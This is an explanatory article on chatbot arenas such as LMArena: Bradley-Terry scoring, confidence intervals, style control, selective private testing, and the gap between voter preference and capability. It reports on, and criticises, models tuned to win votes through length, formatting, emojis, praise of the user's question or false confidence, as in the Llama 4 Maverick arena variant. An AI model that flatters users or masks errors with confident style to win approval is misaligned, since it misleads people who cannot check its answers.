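# The limits of chatbot arenas and private leaderboards as measures of what language models can do

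## How chatbot arenas and leaderboards work

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for testing a computer system, with a rule for scoring the results. Benchmarks for large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are usually lists of questions with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. A leaderboard is a published ranking of models by score. An arena is a site that scores models by users' votes. A user types a question, two anonymous models answer it, and the user picks the answer he or she prefers. The best-known arena is Arena, which was called Chatbot Arena, and then LMArena, until January 2026.

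An arena ranks models by votes. Some companies rank them with their own tests and keep the questions secret, so outsiders can see the scores but can't check the tests behind them. Many researchers use published tests that anyone can download and run again, such as MMLU (multiple-choice questions across school and university subjects) and HumanEval (short programming problems). In *Chatbot Arena*, the founding paper of the arena of that name, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sort benchmarks by whether the questions are fixed or keep arriving fresh, and by whether the marking relies on a right answer or on somebody's preference. MMLU has fixed questions with right answers, while an arena takes fresh questions and records which answers people liked, so it can cover a request for a wedding toast as easily as a sum.

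### From Berkeley project to company

LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the arena in late April 2023. New open models were arriving every week, many of them trained to follow instructions the way ChatGPT does, and their open-ended answers were very hard to grade with a program. People can grade them, but each person applies a ten-point scale differently. Picking the better of two answers avoids that problem. The launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models on about 4,700 votes from the first week.

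Fixed tests were also becoming less useful. Questions that stay online long enough tend to end up in training data (contamination), and a test can't separate strong models once they all score near the maximum. Chiang and colleagues give both as reasons for a live platform. In June 2023 Arena had already complained that tests like MMLU use closed questions with short answers, which is not how people use chatbots. Using new prompts every day looked like a way to avoid all these problems. By January 2024 the site had some 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working with it.

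In 2025 the project became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena on 28 January 2026. At that time it counted more than 5 million users a month. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November ranks 427 models using 9,241,799 votes. Arena has separate leaderboards for web development, search, documents, images and video, and in June it added one for agents, which works differently.

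All nine models from the first week are still on the text leaderboard, and six of them hold its last six places. Their relative order is the same as it was after the first 4,700 votes, except that OpenAssistant's model, which was one place above Stanford's Alpaca in May 2023, is now below it. These models were easy to rank, though, because 311 points separated the top of the first leaderboard from the bottom. Today's leading models are much closer together.

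### One battle, from prompt to score

Chiang and colleagues left the text box in Arena's battle mode empty, with no suggested prompts, because they hoped to capture the variety of real use. But the conversations they had collected by January 2024 were 77% English and mostly brief, averaging 1.3 turns.

When a user submits a prompt, the site picks two models and sends it to both. Arena's rulebook, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least one of the two to be publicly available. The other may be an unreleased model under a code name. At least a fifth of battles must pair two public models. Public models normally have an equal chance of being picked, though Arena makes adjustments for the sake of "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience".

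The two answers appear side by side without the models' names. In the design that Chiang and colleagues describe, the user can vote for either answer, declare a tie, mark both as bad, or keep chatting until one model seems better. The names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026), the next prompt then goes to a new pair of models, even within the same chat. Only votes on anonymous answers count toward the leaderboard, according to Arena's *FAQ*, which excludes votes from another mode where users choose both models by name.

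Arena also discards some of the anonymous votes. It excludes votes from users who ask a model its name, because they are trying to break the anonymity. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these make up under 4% of the total. Arena also thins out the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes around 10%. Since September 2025, it has also excluded users whose voting looks statistically abnormal.

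Arena also collects votes from ordinary chats between a user and one named model. In March 2026 it began turning 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and it has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. These votes come from longer and harder prompts, but they favor the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena now estimates both biases and removes them from the scores.

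This leaves a long table in which each row holds a pair of models and a result. Arena computes every score from the whole table rather than adding a fixed number of points to the winner after each vote. A vote can therefore slightly change the score of a model that took no part in the battle, because that model's score depends on the strength of the opponents it has met. A new model joins the leaderboard once its rating has settled and it has received at least 1,000 votes.

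### From votes to scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit led from the AI company Cohere, points out that a simple win rate ignores which opponents a model faced. Suppose model X wins 70% of its battles against opponents rated 1,300, while model Y wins half of its battles against opponents rated 1,500. X has the higher win rate, but on Arena's scale X scores about 1,447 and Y scores 1,500.

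The scale comes from the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each competitor a single number for strength and derives from two such numbers the chance that one beats the other:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(a-b)/400}}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the scores of A and B. Equal scores give each model a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 400 points gives the higher-scoring model odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. The 400 and the 10 are conventions from chess ratings and only set the units. The predictions depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 points to every model would leave them unchanged. A score of 1,527 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another score.

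To get from votes to scores, Arena runs the formula backwards and looks for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. With two models this is simple. If A wins 60 battles out of 100, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the formula gives 1.5 to 1 when A leads by 70 points. With hundreds of models a computer searches for the set of scores that maximises

$$\sum_t w_t \left[ h_t \log p_t + (1-h_t)\log(1-p_t) \right]$$

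where *t* runs over the battles, *p* is the chance the formula gives to the first model of the pair, and *h* is 1 if that model won, 0 if it lost and ½ for a tie. The weight *w* is smaller for pairs that meet often, so that a popular pairing does not dominate the result. It is easy to add further terms for other influences on the vote, and Arena does this for the length and formatting of answers, a correction it calls style control.

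The arena did not start out this way. Its first leaderboard used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings after each game:

$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K(S - E)$$

*S* is the result, *E* is the result predicted from the old ratings, and *K* sets how far one game can move a rating. If *K* is 4 and two models have equal ratings, the winner gains 2 points and the loser drops 2. This method suits chess, where players improve, recent games should count more, and federations around the world need to update ratings without a central computer. It is a poor fit for language models, because most of them do not change after release and all their battles are in one database.

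Elo ratings depended on the order in which votes arrived. They also depended on *K*. A large value made the ratings unstable, and a small one kept good new models from rising. For a while, LMSYS worked around the dependence on order by shuffling the votes 1,000 times and recomputing the ratings. In December 2023 Arena switched to Bradley-Terry, which uses all the votes together and ignores their order. The average ratings hardly changed, but they became more stable, and the uncertainty estimates, which had been too wide, improved.

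Leaderboards can use rating systems other than Bradley-Terry. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a comparison in which researchers gave several systems a portion of the votes from two collections, one of them from Chatbot Arena, and checked the resulting rankings against win rates in the remaining votes. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results, especially where some models had many more comparisons than others. Bradley-Terry could match its accuracy only when the comparisons were evenly spread. Arena's are very uneven. Among the ten leading models in November 2026, one had about 4,000 votes and another about 84,000. Arena improved its weighting in July 2025 to address such imbalances, which meets at least part of the objection but widened the margins of error.

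### What the formula takes for granted

The votes have to be a fair sample of how each model performs. Arena says its weights keep the scores unbiased no matter how often it shows each model, which seems right. But weights cannot correct for who votes or for results that never reach the board. Singh and colleagues say the sample is unfair mainly because of these missing results, since a provider can test several versions of a model and publish only the best.

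Conditions also have to stay constant. Because the calculation ignores the order of votes, it treats one from 2023 and one from 2026 as evidence about the same contest, with the same models in front of the same kind of crowd. Arena ran into this as soon as it changed methods. When it separated two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. Perhaps users did prefer the older one. But the March version had left the site in late June, so perhaps the users or their prompts had changed since, or perhaps the older model had gained by never meeting the newer competition. Arena brought it back to find out, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well. (Most cases do not get this treatment. A provider can also change a hosted model without telling anyone, which Arena can only try to prevent by pinning a dated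 version.)

Finally, the battles have to form one connected network. A and C never have to meet, as long as a chain of other opponents links them. If the models fell into two groups that never battled each other, the formula could rank the models within each group but could not compare models across groups. Comparing models through a chain of opponents also assumes that strength carries over, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C by a predictable margin.

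People's preferences may not fit a single set of scores. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each in 60 battles out of 100. The first two results imply that A should beat C about 69% of the time, so no three scores can reproduce all three results. As a compromise, the calculation spaces the models 47 points apart, which predicts 57% for A against B and for B against C, and 63% for A against C, instead of the actual 60%. Chiang and colleagues note that the usual statistics still work when the formula does not quite hold, because the scores settle on the best available fit and the margins of error describe the noise around it. Those margins do not include the error caused by the misfit itself.

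### Reading the board of November 2026

On 22 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text board with 1,527. In seventh place was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 1,503. Six places sound like a lot. The gap is 24 points, and

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-24/400}} \approx 0.534$$

so the leader should take about 53.4% of the votes between the two. The same sum for some other gaps on that board:

| Gemini 4 Carbon against | Lead in points | Expected share of votes |
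|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (2nd) | 7 | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (7th) | 24 | 53.4% |
| Granite 4.1 8B, a small open model from IBM | 222 | 78.2% |
| A model 400 points lower | 400 | 90.9% |

Even the small IBM model, more than 200 points down, should take over a fifth of the votes against the leader.

The 53.4% figure counts each tie as half a win, but Arena can also compute the leaderboard without ties. In a slightly earlier snapshot, first and seventh place were 24 points apart with ties included, the same gap as on 22 November. Without ties, they scored 1,550 and 1,520. With that 30-point gap, the first-place model would win about 54.3% of the votes that picked a winner between the two, leaving about 46% for the seventh-place model.

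Scores also depend partly on chance, because a different set of users on a different day would have produced somewhat different results. The confidence interval, shown as a ± figure beside each score, gives the range compatible with the votes collected. Arena used to calculate it by repeatedly resampling its own votes and recomputing the leaderboard, but since July 2025 it has used a formula that gives nearly the same answer much faster. The code that LMArena released for its leaderboards computes 95% intervals, which miss the true value about one time in twenty. On a leaderboard of 427 models, about twenty therefore probably have true scores outside their intervals.

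*AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the board by the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed the leader at 1,527 ± 10 on 4,262 votes and Claude Opus 4.6 at 1,503 ± 3 on 84,188. For a model facing evenly matched opponents whose own strength is well known, the 95% interval extends about 681/√*n* points either way after *n* votes. That gives 10.4 points for the leader and 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, close to the published figures (ties and weights account for small differences). Halving the interval takes four times as many votes. Intervals get very wide on small boards. In December 2025, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) showed a board with only 52,096 votes in all, on which the first-place model had 179 votes and an interval of ± 47.

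The intervals support Gemini 4 Carbon's 24-point lead over Claude Opus 4.6, but not its 7-point lead over the second-place model. Gemini's true score plausibly lies between 1,517 and 1,537, and Claude's between 1,500 and 1,506. Across those ranges, Gemini's expected share against Claude runs from about 51.6% to 55.3%, so it is almost certainly ahead, but not by much. The second-place model's score, 1,520 ± 5, overlaps Gemini's range, so the order of the top two could easily be the reverse.

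Arena prints two figures for each model to show this uncertainty. The raw rank is the model's place in the order of scores, with no ties. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst place the model could hold. The best place is one more than the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst is one more than the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In the earlier snapshot, the leader stood at 1,526 ± 10, and two other models had intervals that reached above 1,516, the bottom of its own, so its spread was 1 to 3. The model in seventh place, at 1,502 ± 5, had two models clearly above it and eleven more that might have been, so its spread was 3 to 14. On the small board of December 2025, the model in first place had a spread of 1 to 38.

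Arena's explanation adds that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but that rule is too generous. Taken literally, it makes the first and seventh models in the earlier snapshot a tie, since both spreads include third place. Yet the bottom of the first model's score interval was 1,516, above the top of the seventh model's, which was 1,507. Score intervals are therefore a better guide when choosing between two particular models.

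## What a vote measures, and how it differs from capability

An Arena score estimates how often users will pick one model's answer over another's. People who buy or build models usually want to know whether a model can do a given job correctly. Anyone who uses the score to judge this must assume that voters can tell which answer is right, that they vote for it when they can, and that their prompts resemble the job.

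For some prompts, these assumptions are fine. If a user asks for a short program, runs both answers and votes for the one that works, the vote is a small capability test. A user who asks whether a drug is safe in pregnancy and gets two fluent but contradictory answers is much less able to judge which is right, because they asked without knowing the answer.

### When the voter can't check the answer

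*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 conversations between people and chatbots. Twelve responses contained factual claims, and 9 of the 12 had at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible: slightly wrong numbers, invented book titles attributed to real authors, and dubious statistics that reputable sources also repeat. Two concerned health, including an underestimate of how many women die in pregnancy in the United States. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Fifty conversations are too few to give a rate, but they do show that voters can miss errors because nothing about the answer looks wrong. One user, an expert on Italian comics, did catch the model inventing things by testing it until it made a mistake.

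People pick the more correct answer more often when they can see the source material, but less reliably than one might hope. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight annotators compared 96 pairs of answers alongside the source text. They rated 39 pairs equally good. In the other 57, they preferred the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72% (95% interval 59% to 82%). A model judge produced the correctness scores, so some of the 16 disagreements may be the judge's mistakes rather than the annotators'. Arena voters normally have no source text to consult.

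An arena can live with a lot of careless voters. If their mistakes are random, they cancel out over thousands of battles, and the better model still comes out ahead by a smaller margin. Mistakes that lean one way don't cancel. Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly and model B 70%, independently of each other. In 27% of battles only A is right, in 7% only B is right, and in the remaining 66% they are both right or both wrong. What A's lead looks like on Arena's scale then depends on the voters:

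| How voters decide | A's share of votes | A's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| They always spot a lone wrong answer, and otherwise toss a coin | 60% | 70 |
| They spot it half the time, and otherwise toss a coin | 55% | 35 |
| They spot it half the time, and otherwise pick B 56% of the time because they like how it writes | 50% | 0 |

A mild preference for B's style is therefore enough to hide a 20-point difference in accuracy, and collecting more votes would only make the wrong conclusion look more precise. The numbers are invented, except 56%, which is close to the advantage longer answers had on Arena in 2024.

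### What else wins votes

A correct answer must get the same mark on a test of correctness whether it is written as a plain paragraph or with headers, bold type and a bulleted list. Voters can still prefer one version, and there is decent evidence that they would.

In one example from outside the arenas, *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants looked at notes on ableist language, some written by a person and some by an AI system. They agreed with both about equally often when judging sentence by sentence, but when asked which set of notes they preferred overall, 43.9% chose the AI's and 23.4% the person's, with the rest undecided. The researchers attributed the difference to style and structure. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't present the same notes in two formats, so something else about the AI's notes could have appealed to people.

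*Feedback Forensics* (2025) uses Arena's own data to compare the traits of the answers users chose with those of the answers they rejected. Users favored answers that were well formatted, long and confident. They also favored factually correct answers, which gives some support to reading the scores as a measure of capability. Confidence is the most worrying of these traits because, although it reduces needless doubt about a correct answer, it also hides mistakes, and a voter who can't check the answer can't tell which it is doing. In a second set of votes, from both experts and non-experts, the non-experts seemed to use simpler rules of thumb.

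Surge AI makes a far harsher claim. It reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its two examples, the winning answer said Dorothy speaks a line in *The Wizard of Oz* when she first sees the Emerald City, while the losing answer correctly said she speaks it when she arrives in Oz. In the other, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The second error is more embarrassing because the voter could have used a calculator to find that the round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117.

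The 52% figure is weaker evidence than the examples. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the votes, who rated them, whether the raters knew which answer had won, or how it handled ties. If voter and rater each had to pick one of two answers, a voter tossing a coin would disagree with the rater 50% of the time. At face value, 52% would therefore mean that Arena votes contain no information about what Surge considers a good answer, which is hard to believe because correct answers measurably do better in the same arena. Perhaps the 500 votes weren't a random sample, or many were close calls on which two careful people would also disagree. Surge heads the passage "52% Wrong", which treats its own opinion as the correct answer. It also has a commercial interest, since it sells data labeled by paid, vetted people, the obvious alternative to anonymous volunteers. The pan answer is still wrong, and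 Surge's general complaint, that nobody removes voters who repeatedly miss false claims, doesn't depend on the 52%.

### Taking style out of the score

Arena's main response to these problems is style control, which estimates how much length and formatting contributed to the votes and removes that contribution. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applied this method after users kept asking in 2024 why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low.

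The ordinary Bradley-Terry calculation explains each vote by the difference between two strengths. Style control adds four more terms to the explanation:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_{\text{length}} + \gamma_2 z_{\text{headers}} + \gamma_3 z_{\text{bold}} + \gamma_4 z_{\text{lists}}$$

The *β*s are the strengths of the two models. Each *z* measures how the two answers in this particular battle differ on one feature, and each *γ* is the weight that voters turn out to give that feature. For length, LMSYS starts from

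$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

and then normalizes the result so that the four weights are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. An answer of 520 tokens (pieces of words) against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. LMSYS then fits the weights to the votes together with the strengths. In effect, a long answer becomes an opponent with a rating of its own. What is left in *β* is the model's strength against an opponent that writes at the same length with the same amount of formatting.

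This works only because each model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, so the calculation can compare how the model does with short answers and with long ones. If each model always wrote answers of one fixed length, nobody could tell whether users liked the model or the length.

LMSYS found weights of 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If LMSYS normalized these features in the usual way, by standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than its opponent's wins 56% of the time between equally strong models. That is worth 43 points on Arena's scale, more than the 24 points between first and seventh place in November 2026. The same increase in lists, headers or bold is worth 3 to 5 points. When LMSYS corrected for formatting but not length, the weight for lists rose to 0.111 and the weight for bold to 0.056. Long answers tend to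 contain more of both, so those weights included some of the effect of length.

The ranking moved quite a bit:

| Model | Rank without control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Three of these models had shared sixth place, but with the effect of style removed, the best and worst of them were 14 places apart. On hard prompts, Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. LMSYS also reported a substantial rise for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but that model stayed sixth on the overall board and moved from fourth to third on hard prompts.

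It isn't clear that the correction brought the ranking closer to capability. LMSYS acknowledged that its study was observational, meaning that it used whatever answers the models happened to give. A model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer answers, and the explanations may well make those answers better. If so, the length term removes credit the model has earned. To separate style from quality, researchers could show users the same content in randomly assigned lengths and formats, and LMSYS said it hoped to run trials of this kind. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) examines the question using about 137,000 French votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. It compares the adjusted rankings with outside leaderboards to test whether the adjustment improves them, since earlier work had left open whether style is a bias or a sign of quality.

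The correction can also remove too little. If users enjoy having their questions praised, a model that does so gets extra votes, and these raise its estimated strength because the calculation has no term for praise. The same goes for a warm tone, humor and emojis. Arena could add terms for some of these, perhaps by having a language model count the compliments. False confidence is harder to correct for. A term for confidence would also penalize models that are confident and right. To penalize only the wrong ones, Arena would need to know which answers are wrong, and it asks for votes because it has no answer key.

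Scores on the text leaderboard include style control. Arena removed it from the search leaderboard in August 2025 after noticing that style affects votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat. It went back to plain Bradley-Terry there while it studied the difference. Outputs on the image and video leaderboards have no headers or bullet points for style control to count.

Arena has since used the same method to adjust for influences outside the answer itself. In May 2026, it added terms to its text, vision, search and document leaderboards for the two biases in battles made from ordinary chats, one toward the left-hand answer and the other toward the company whose model wrote the earlier turns. The changelog doesn't include the size of either bias.

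The habit of favoring the left-hand answer doesn't help any particular model, as long as each model appears on the left as often as on the right. It only adds noise that pulls the scores together. But the advantage for the company whose model wrote the earlier turns can help particular models. Users choose which models to chat with, so popular companies' models write more of those turns, and the same companies' other models would then have an advantage in more battles. Arena treats all of this advantage as bias, though some of it may be deserved, since a model might continue a conversation more smoothly when the earlier turns came from another of its company's models.

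### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download and advertised a score of 1,417 on LMArena, the second-highest on the leaderboard. The score came from a different version, listed there as Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental.

Meta had customized the arena version of its model to appeal to human voters. Surge AI reproduces its reply to the question "what time is it?", which contained several bulleted options, bold text and emojis but no answer. A chatbot without a clock can't know the time, but it could have said so in one sentence. People who had downloaded the public version noticed that it behaved quite differently from the one in the arena and started asking questions.

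LMArena responded on 8 April with a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog. It released more than 2,000 battles so that people could read the answers and votes. It said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customized model. It promised to update its policies and add the public version to the leaderboard. The public version ranked about 32nd.

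So two versions of one model, from the same company in the same month, ended up some thirty places apart. One can defend the first result up to a point. Real users did prefer those answers, and if Meta had shipped that version, the score would have been an honest description of how much people liked it. But someone who downloaded Maverick because it was second on the board got a model that was nowhere near second. The case also shows how limited the formatting correction is. With style control on, the experimental version dropped only from second to fifth. Most of what voters liked about it therefore wasn't a matter of length, headers, bold type or lists. Meta's tuning could have improved the substance of the answers as well, but chattiness and enthusiasm are at least as likely, and style control has no term for either. (Before the launch Meta had also tested 27 variants in private, which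 raises a separate problem of selection.)

### Seventh on Arena, first on Epoch's index

If votes measure something different from capability, a ranking by votes should differ from a ranking by tests with right answers. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a good test-based ranking for this comparison. It combines 59 benchmarks, including chess puzzles, research mathematics, software repair and office work, into a single scale that covers 264 models.

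The method resembles Bradley-Terry, with benchmarks in place of opponents. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models get better. A model scores close to zero if its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, and close to 100% if it is far above. Epoch AI first rescales the results so that pure guessing counts as zero, and it allows for known faults in the questions. For example, the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the questions in its lower tiers. Epoch notes that the index needs no user votes.

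Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174 on Epoch's index. Two weeks later, it was seventh on Arena's text board with 1,503 ± 9, according to IT之家's weekly digest. Two other Anthropic models had the same rounded score, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, had been on the board since February. No OpenAI model was in the text board's top ten, although GPT-6.2 Astra shares the top of Epoch's index with Fable 5.2. GPT-6 Astra had also led that index earlier, with 166 to Fable 5.1's 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

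The gap between the two rankings could come from differences in the settings tested. Arena's text entry is Fable 5.2 at its "Max" setting, which lets the model think longest before it answers. Epoch takes each model's highest score on each benchmark at any setting, so its figure can combine results from several settings. Artificial Analysis' entry for *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* is a closer match to Arena's because it reports tests at the Max setting. The model also ranked first there, out of 74, on the firm's own index, so the choice of setting probably doesn't explain the gap.

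Two smaller differences remain. Artificial Analysis ran its tests with a "default fallback". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how this worked for the earlier Claude Fable 5. When a safety filter flagged a prompt, the model refused, and the evaluator could either pass the prompt to the older Claude Opus 4.8 or count a failure. Artificial Analysis recorded such a handover on about 8% of its tasks. An arena that handles flagged prompts differently is scoring a slightly different system. The other difference is speed. At Max, Fable 5.2 took nearly four minutes to begin its answer. This delay doesn't affect a benchmark score, but it may affect a person's vote.

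On Arena's text board, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 1,506 ± 6 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 1,503 ± 9, which is no detectable difference. The most likely explanation is that voters asked mostly everyday questions and correctly judged the two models to be about equally good at them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable 5.2 as a tool for "the most daunting technical challenges". In the review *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds it well worth having for difficult, complex or long tasks, but not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for everyday purposes, and worse for editing.

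Arena's front-end leaderboard, where users ask for web pages and vote between two results, supports that reading. Fable 5.2, at a setting called xHigh, ranked first with a score of 1,824, and Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader on text, ranked fourth with 1,769. Their scores imply that Fable 5.2 should win about 58% of the votes between them on web pages, but about 47% on text. Both leaderboards use human votes, but the task differs, and perhaps also how easily voters can check the result, since they can test whether a button on a web page works.

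Epoch's index is also an imperfect measure of capability. Epoch concedes that describing a model by a single number is over-simplified, and Lee's breakdown supports this: GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. Developers themselves reported the scores for 14 of the 59 benchmarks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two at the top of the index.

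### Whose prompts?

Most of the 50 conversations in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* had nothing to do with facts. People asked for recipes and cities to visit, or talked about their feelings, politics or morals. Many such requests have no right answer. For those requests, preference is a real property of the product, and a vote is a sensible way to measure it. A company that wants a model to write friendly emails to its customers has good reason to care which one people like, but much less reason to use the same score to choose a model for its tax returns.

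Everyday prompts also shrink differences in accuracy, because many of them don't depend on facts. In the example of models A and B, if voters always notice when only one of the two answers is wrong, A leads by 70 points on factual questions. If only 24% of prompts depend on facts, as in those 50 conversations, and the two models are equally pleasant on the rest, A's overall lead falls to about 17 points, or a few places on the leaderboard.

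Arena has tried to deal with this by sorting the prompts. In November 2025 it introduced Arena Expert, a leaderboard that uses only the 5.5% of prompts with the most depth and specificity. An older category for hard prompts includes about a third. At the same time, Arena added eight leaderboards for occupational fields, including mathematics, medicine and healthcare, legal and government, and software. Arena reports that Expert prompts separate the models more sharply. Votes on legal questions are also more useful to a law firm than votes on unrelated topics.

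But these categories select prompts, not voters with relevant expertise. A pharmacist and a worried parent can both write a detailed question about a drug interaction, but only the pharmacist can judge whether the answer is correct. People who write expert prompts probably know more than average, though some will have written at length because they didn't understand the subject.

The smaller boards are also less precise. Fable 5.2 had 5,216 votes on the text board in late November. If 5.5% of those came from Expert prompts, it had about 287 Expert votes, which gives an interval of roughly ±40 points. On the overall text board, 39 points separated first place from 22nd. At the same share, Opus 4.6, with 84,188 votes, would have about 4,600 Expert votes and an interval of ±10 points.

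## Testing many versions in private and publishing the best

Arena lets a company enter several unreleased variants of a model under code names, see how voters like each one, and release the winner without publishing the other variants' scores. An interval of ±10 points is about right for a model picked before anyone saw its score, but too narrow for one that its maker picked because the score was high.

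Singh and colleagues put this complaint first in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Eight of the thirteen authors work at Cohere or its research arm, Cohere Labs, and the other five at universities and the Allen Institute for AI. Cohere competes on Arena and had entered five model families there by March 2025. In late 2024 its researchers noticed that one of these families, Aya Expanse, seemed to get fewer battles than the big companies' models, and in November they asked Arena why. During those discussions they learned that some providers were testing several variants in private. The study therefore began as a competitor's grievance, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Competing on Arena also gave them data that a neutral outsider would have lacked, such as the prompts Arena had sent to Cohere's models.

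The researchers examined about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Very little of this data could reveal private testing, because Arena apparently removes private battles from what it releases. To find the privately tested models, they wrote a script that used the site like an ordinary visitor.

### Asking anonymous models who they are

Between January and March 2025 the script collected 5,864 battles, at about 150 a day. It asked both models "Who are you?", and many of the unnamed ones answered that they were Llama, trained by Meta. The script then asked something easy, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. Arena doesn't count votes cast after a question about a model's identity, so the script shouldn't have affected any scores.

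"The Leaderboard Illusion" found 27 private models from Meta on the main arena, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Cohere had 4, which it had entered for the study. A shorter search of the vision arena found 16 more from Meta, for a total of 43. The researchers traced none of the private models to an academic lab, though they couldn't identify the provider of 14 of them.

A model's account of who made it is weak evidence. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT or as a Google model. An Amazon variant code-named raspberry usually didn't name its maker, though it named Amazon three times, and one of the 27 variants attributed to Meta was identified from a single reply. But at least fourteen of Meta's variants identified themselves more than twenty times each. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of the paper but not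 the count of 27.

It is easy to read too much into that number, though. It counts labels, and Meta may have been working on more than one model, so it isn't necessarily the number of attempts at Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers also never saw the private scores, which means that they couldn't tell whether Meta released its top scorer. (They write that Meta tested all 27 in March alone, but their own records show two of them in battles in February.)

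Private testing was routine by then. In *Celebrating Community Impact*, published about two years after the launch, LMArena counted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. Singh and colleagues suspect that several variants were often in testing at once. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google took it back a day later with another version. Nobody trains a large model from scratch in a week, so Google must have been developing both versions at the same time. But it could have finished them a week apart, so the dates don't show that it tested both at once.

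### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company tests two copies of the same model, which has a true score of 1,200, and chance is equally likely to raise or lower each measured score by 6 points. Each copy averages 1,200. The higher of the two scores is 1,206 three times in four, and 1,194 only when both scores are lowered, so it averages 1,203. By always publishing the higher score, the company gains an average of 3 points without improving the model.

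Singh and colleagues prove the general case in a few lines. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that one measured score comes out at or below *x*. The highest of *N* independent scores is at or below *x* only if all *N* of them are, and the chance of that is *F*(*x*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The expected gain from taking the highest score is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } N] - \mathbb{E}[\text{one score}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left( F(x) - F(x)^N \right) dx$$

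A number between 0 and 1 gets smaller when multiplied by itself, so the expression in brackets is positive wherever the outcome is uncertain. The gain is zero only if every score is certain to be the same.

One variant can score above another because it was lucky with its voters or because voters really like it better. The proof doesn't distinguish between the two, although only luck makes the published score wrong.

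To separate the two, let *s* be the standard deviation of the chance error in each score, and *t* the standard deviation of the true scores among the variants. If both follow a bell curve, the winner's measured score exceeds the average of all *N* variants by

$$c(N)\sqrt{s^2+t^2}$$

on average. Here *c*(*N*) is the expected highest value among *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50, so the first few extra variants help the most. Chance error accounts for a share *s*²/(*s*² + *t*²) of the variance in the measured scores, and on average it accounts for the same share of the winner's lead. The luck in that lead is therefore

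$$c(N)\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+t^2}}$$

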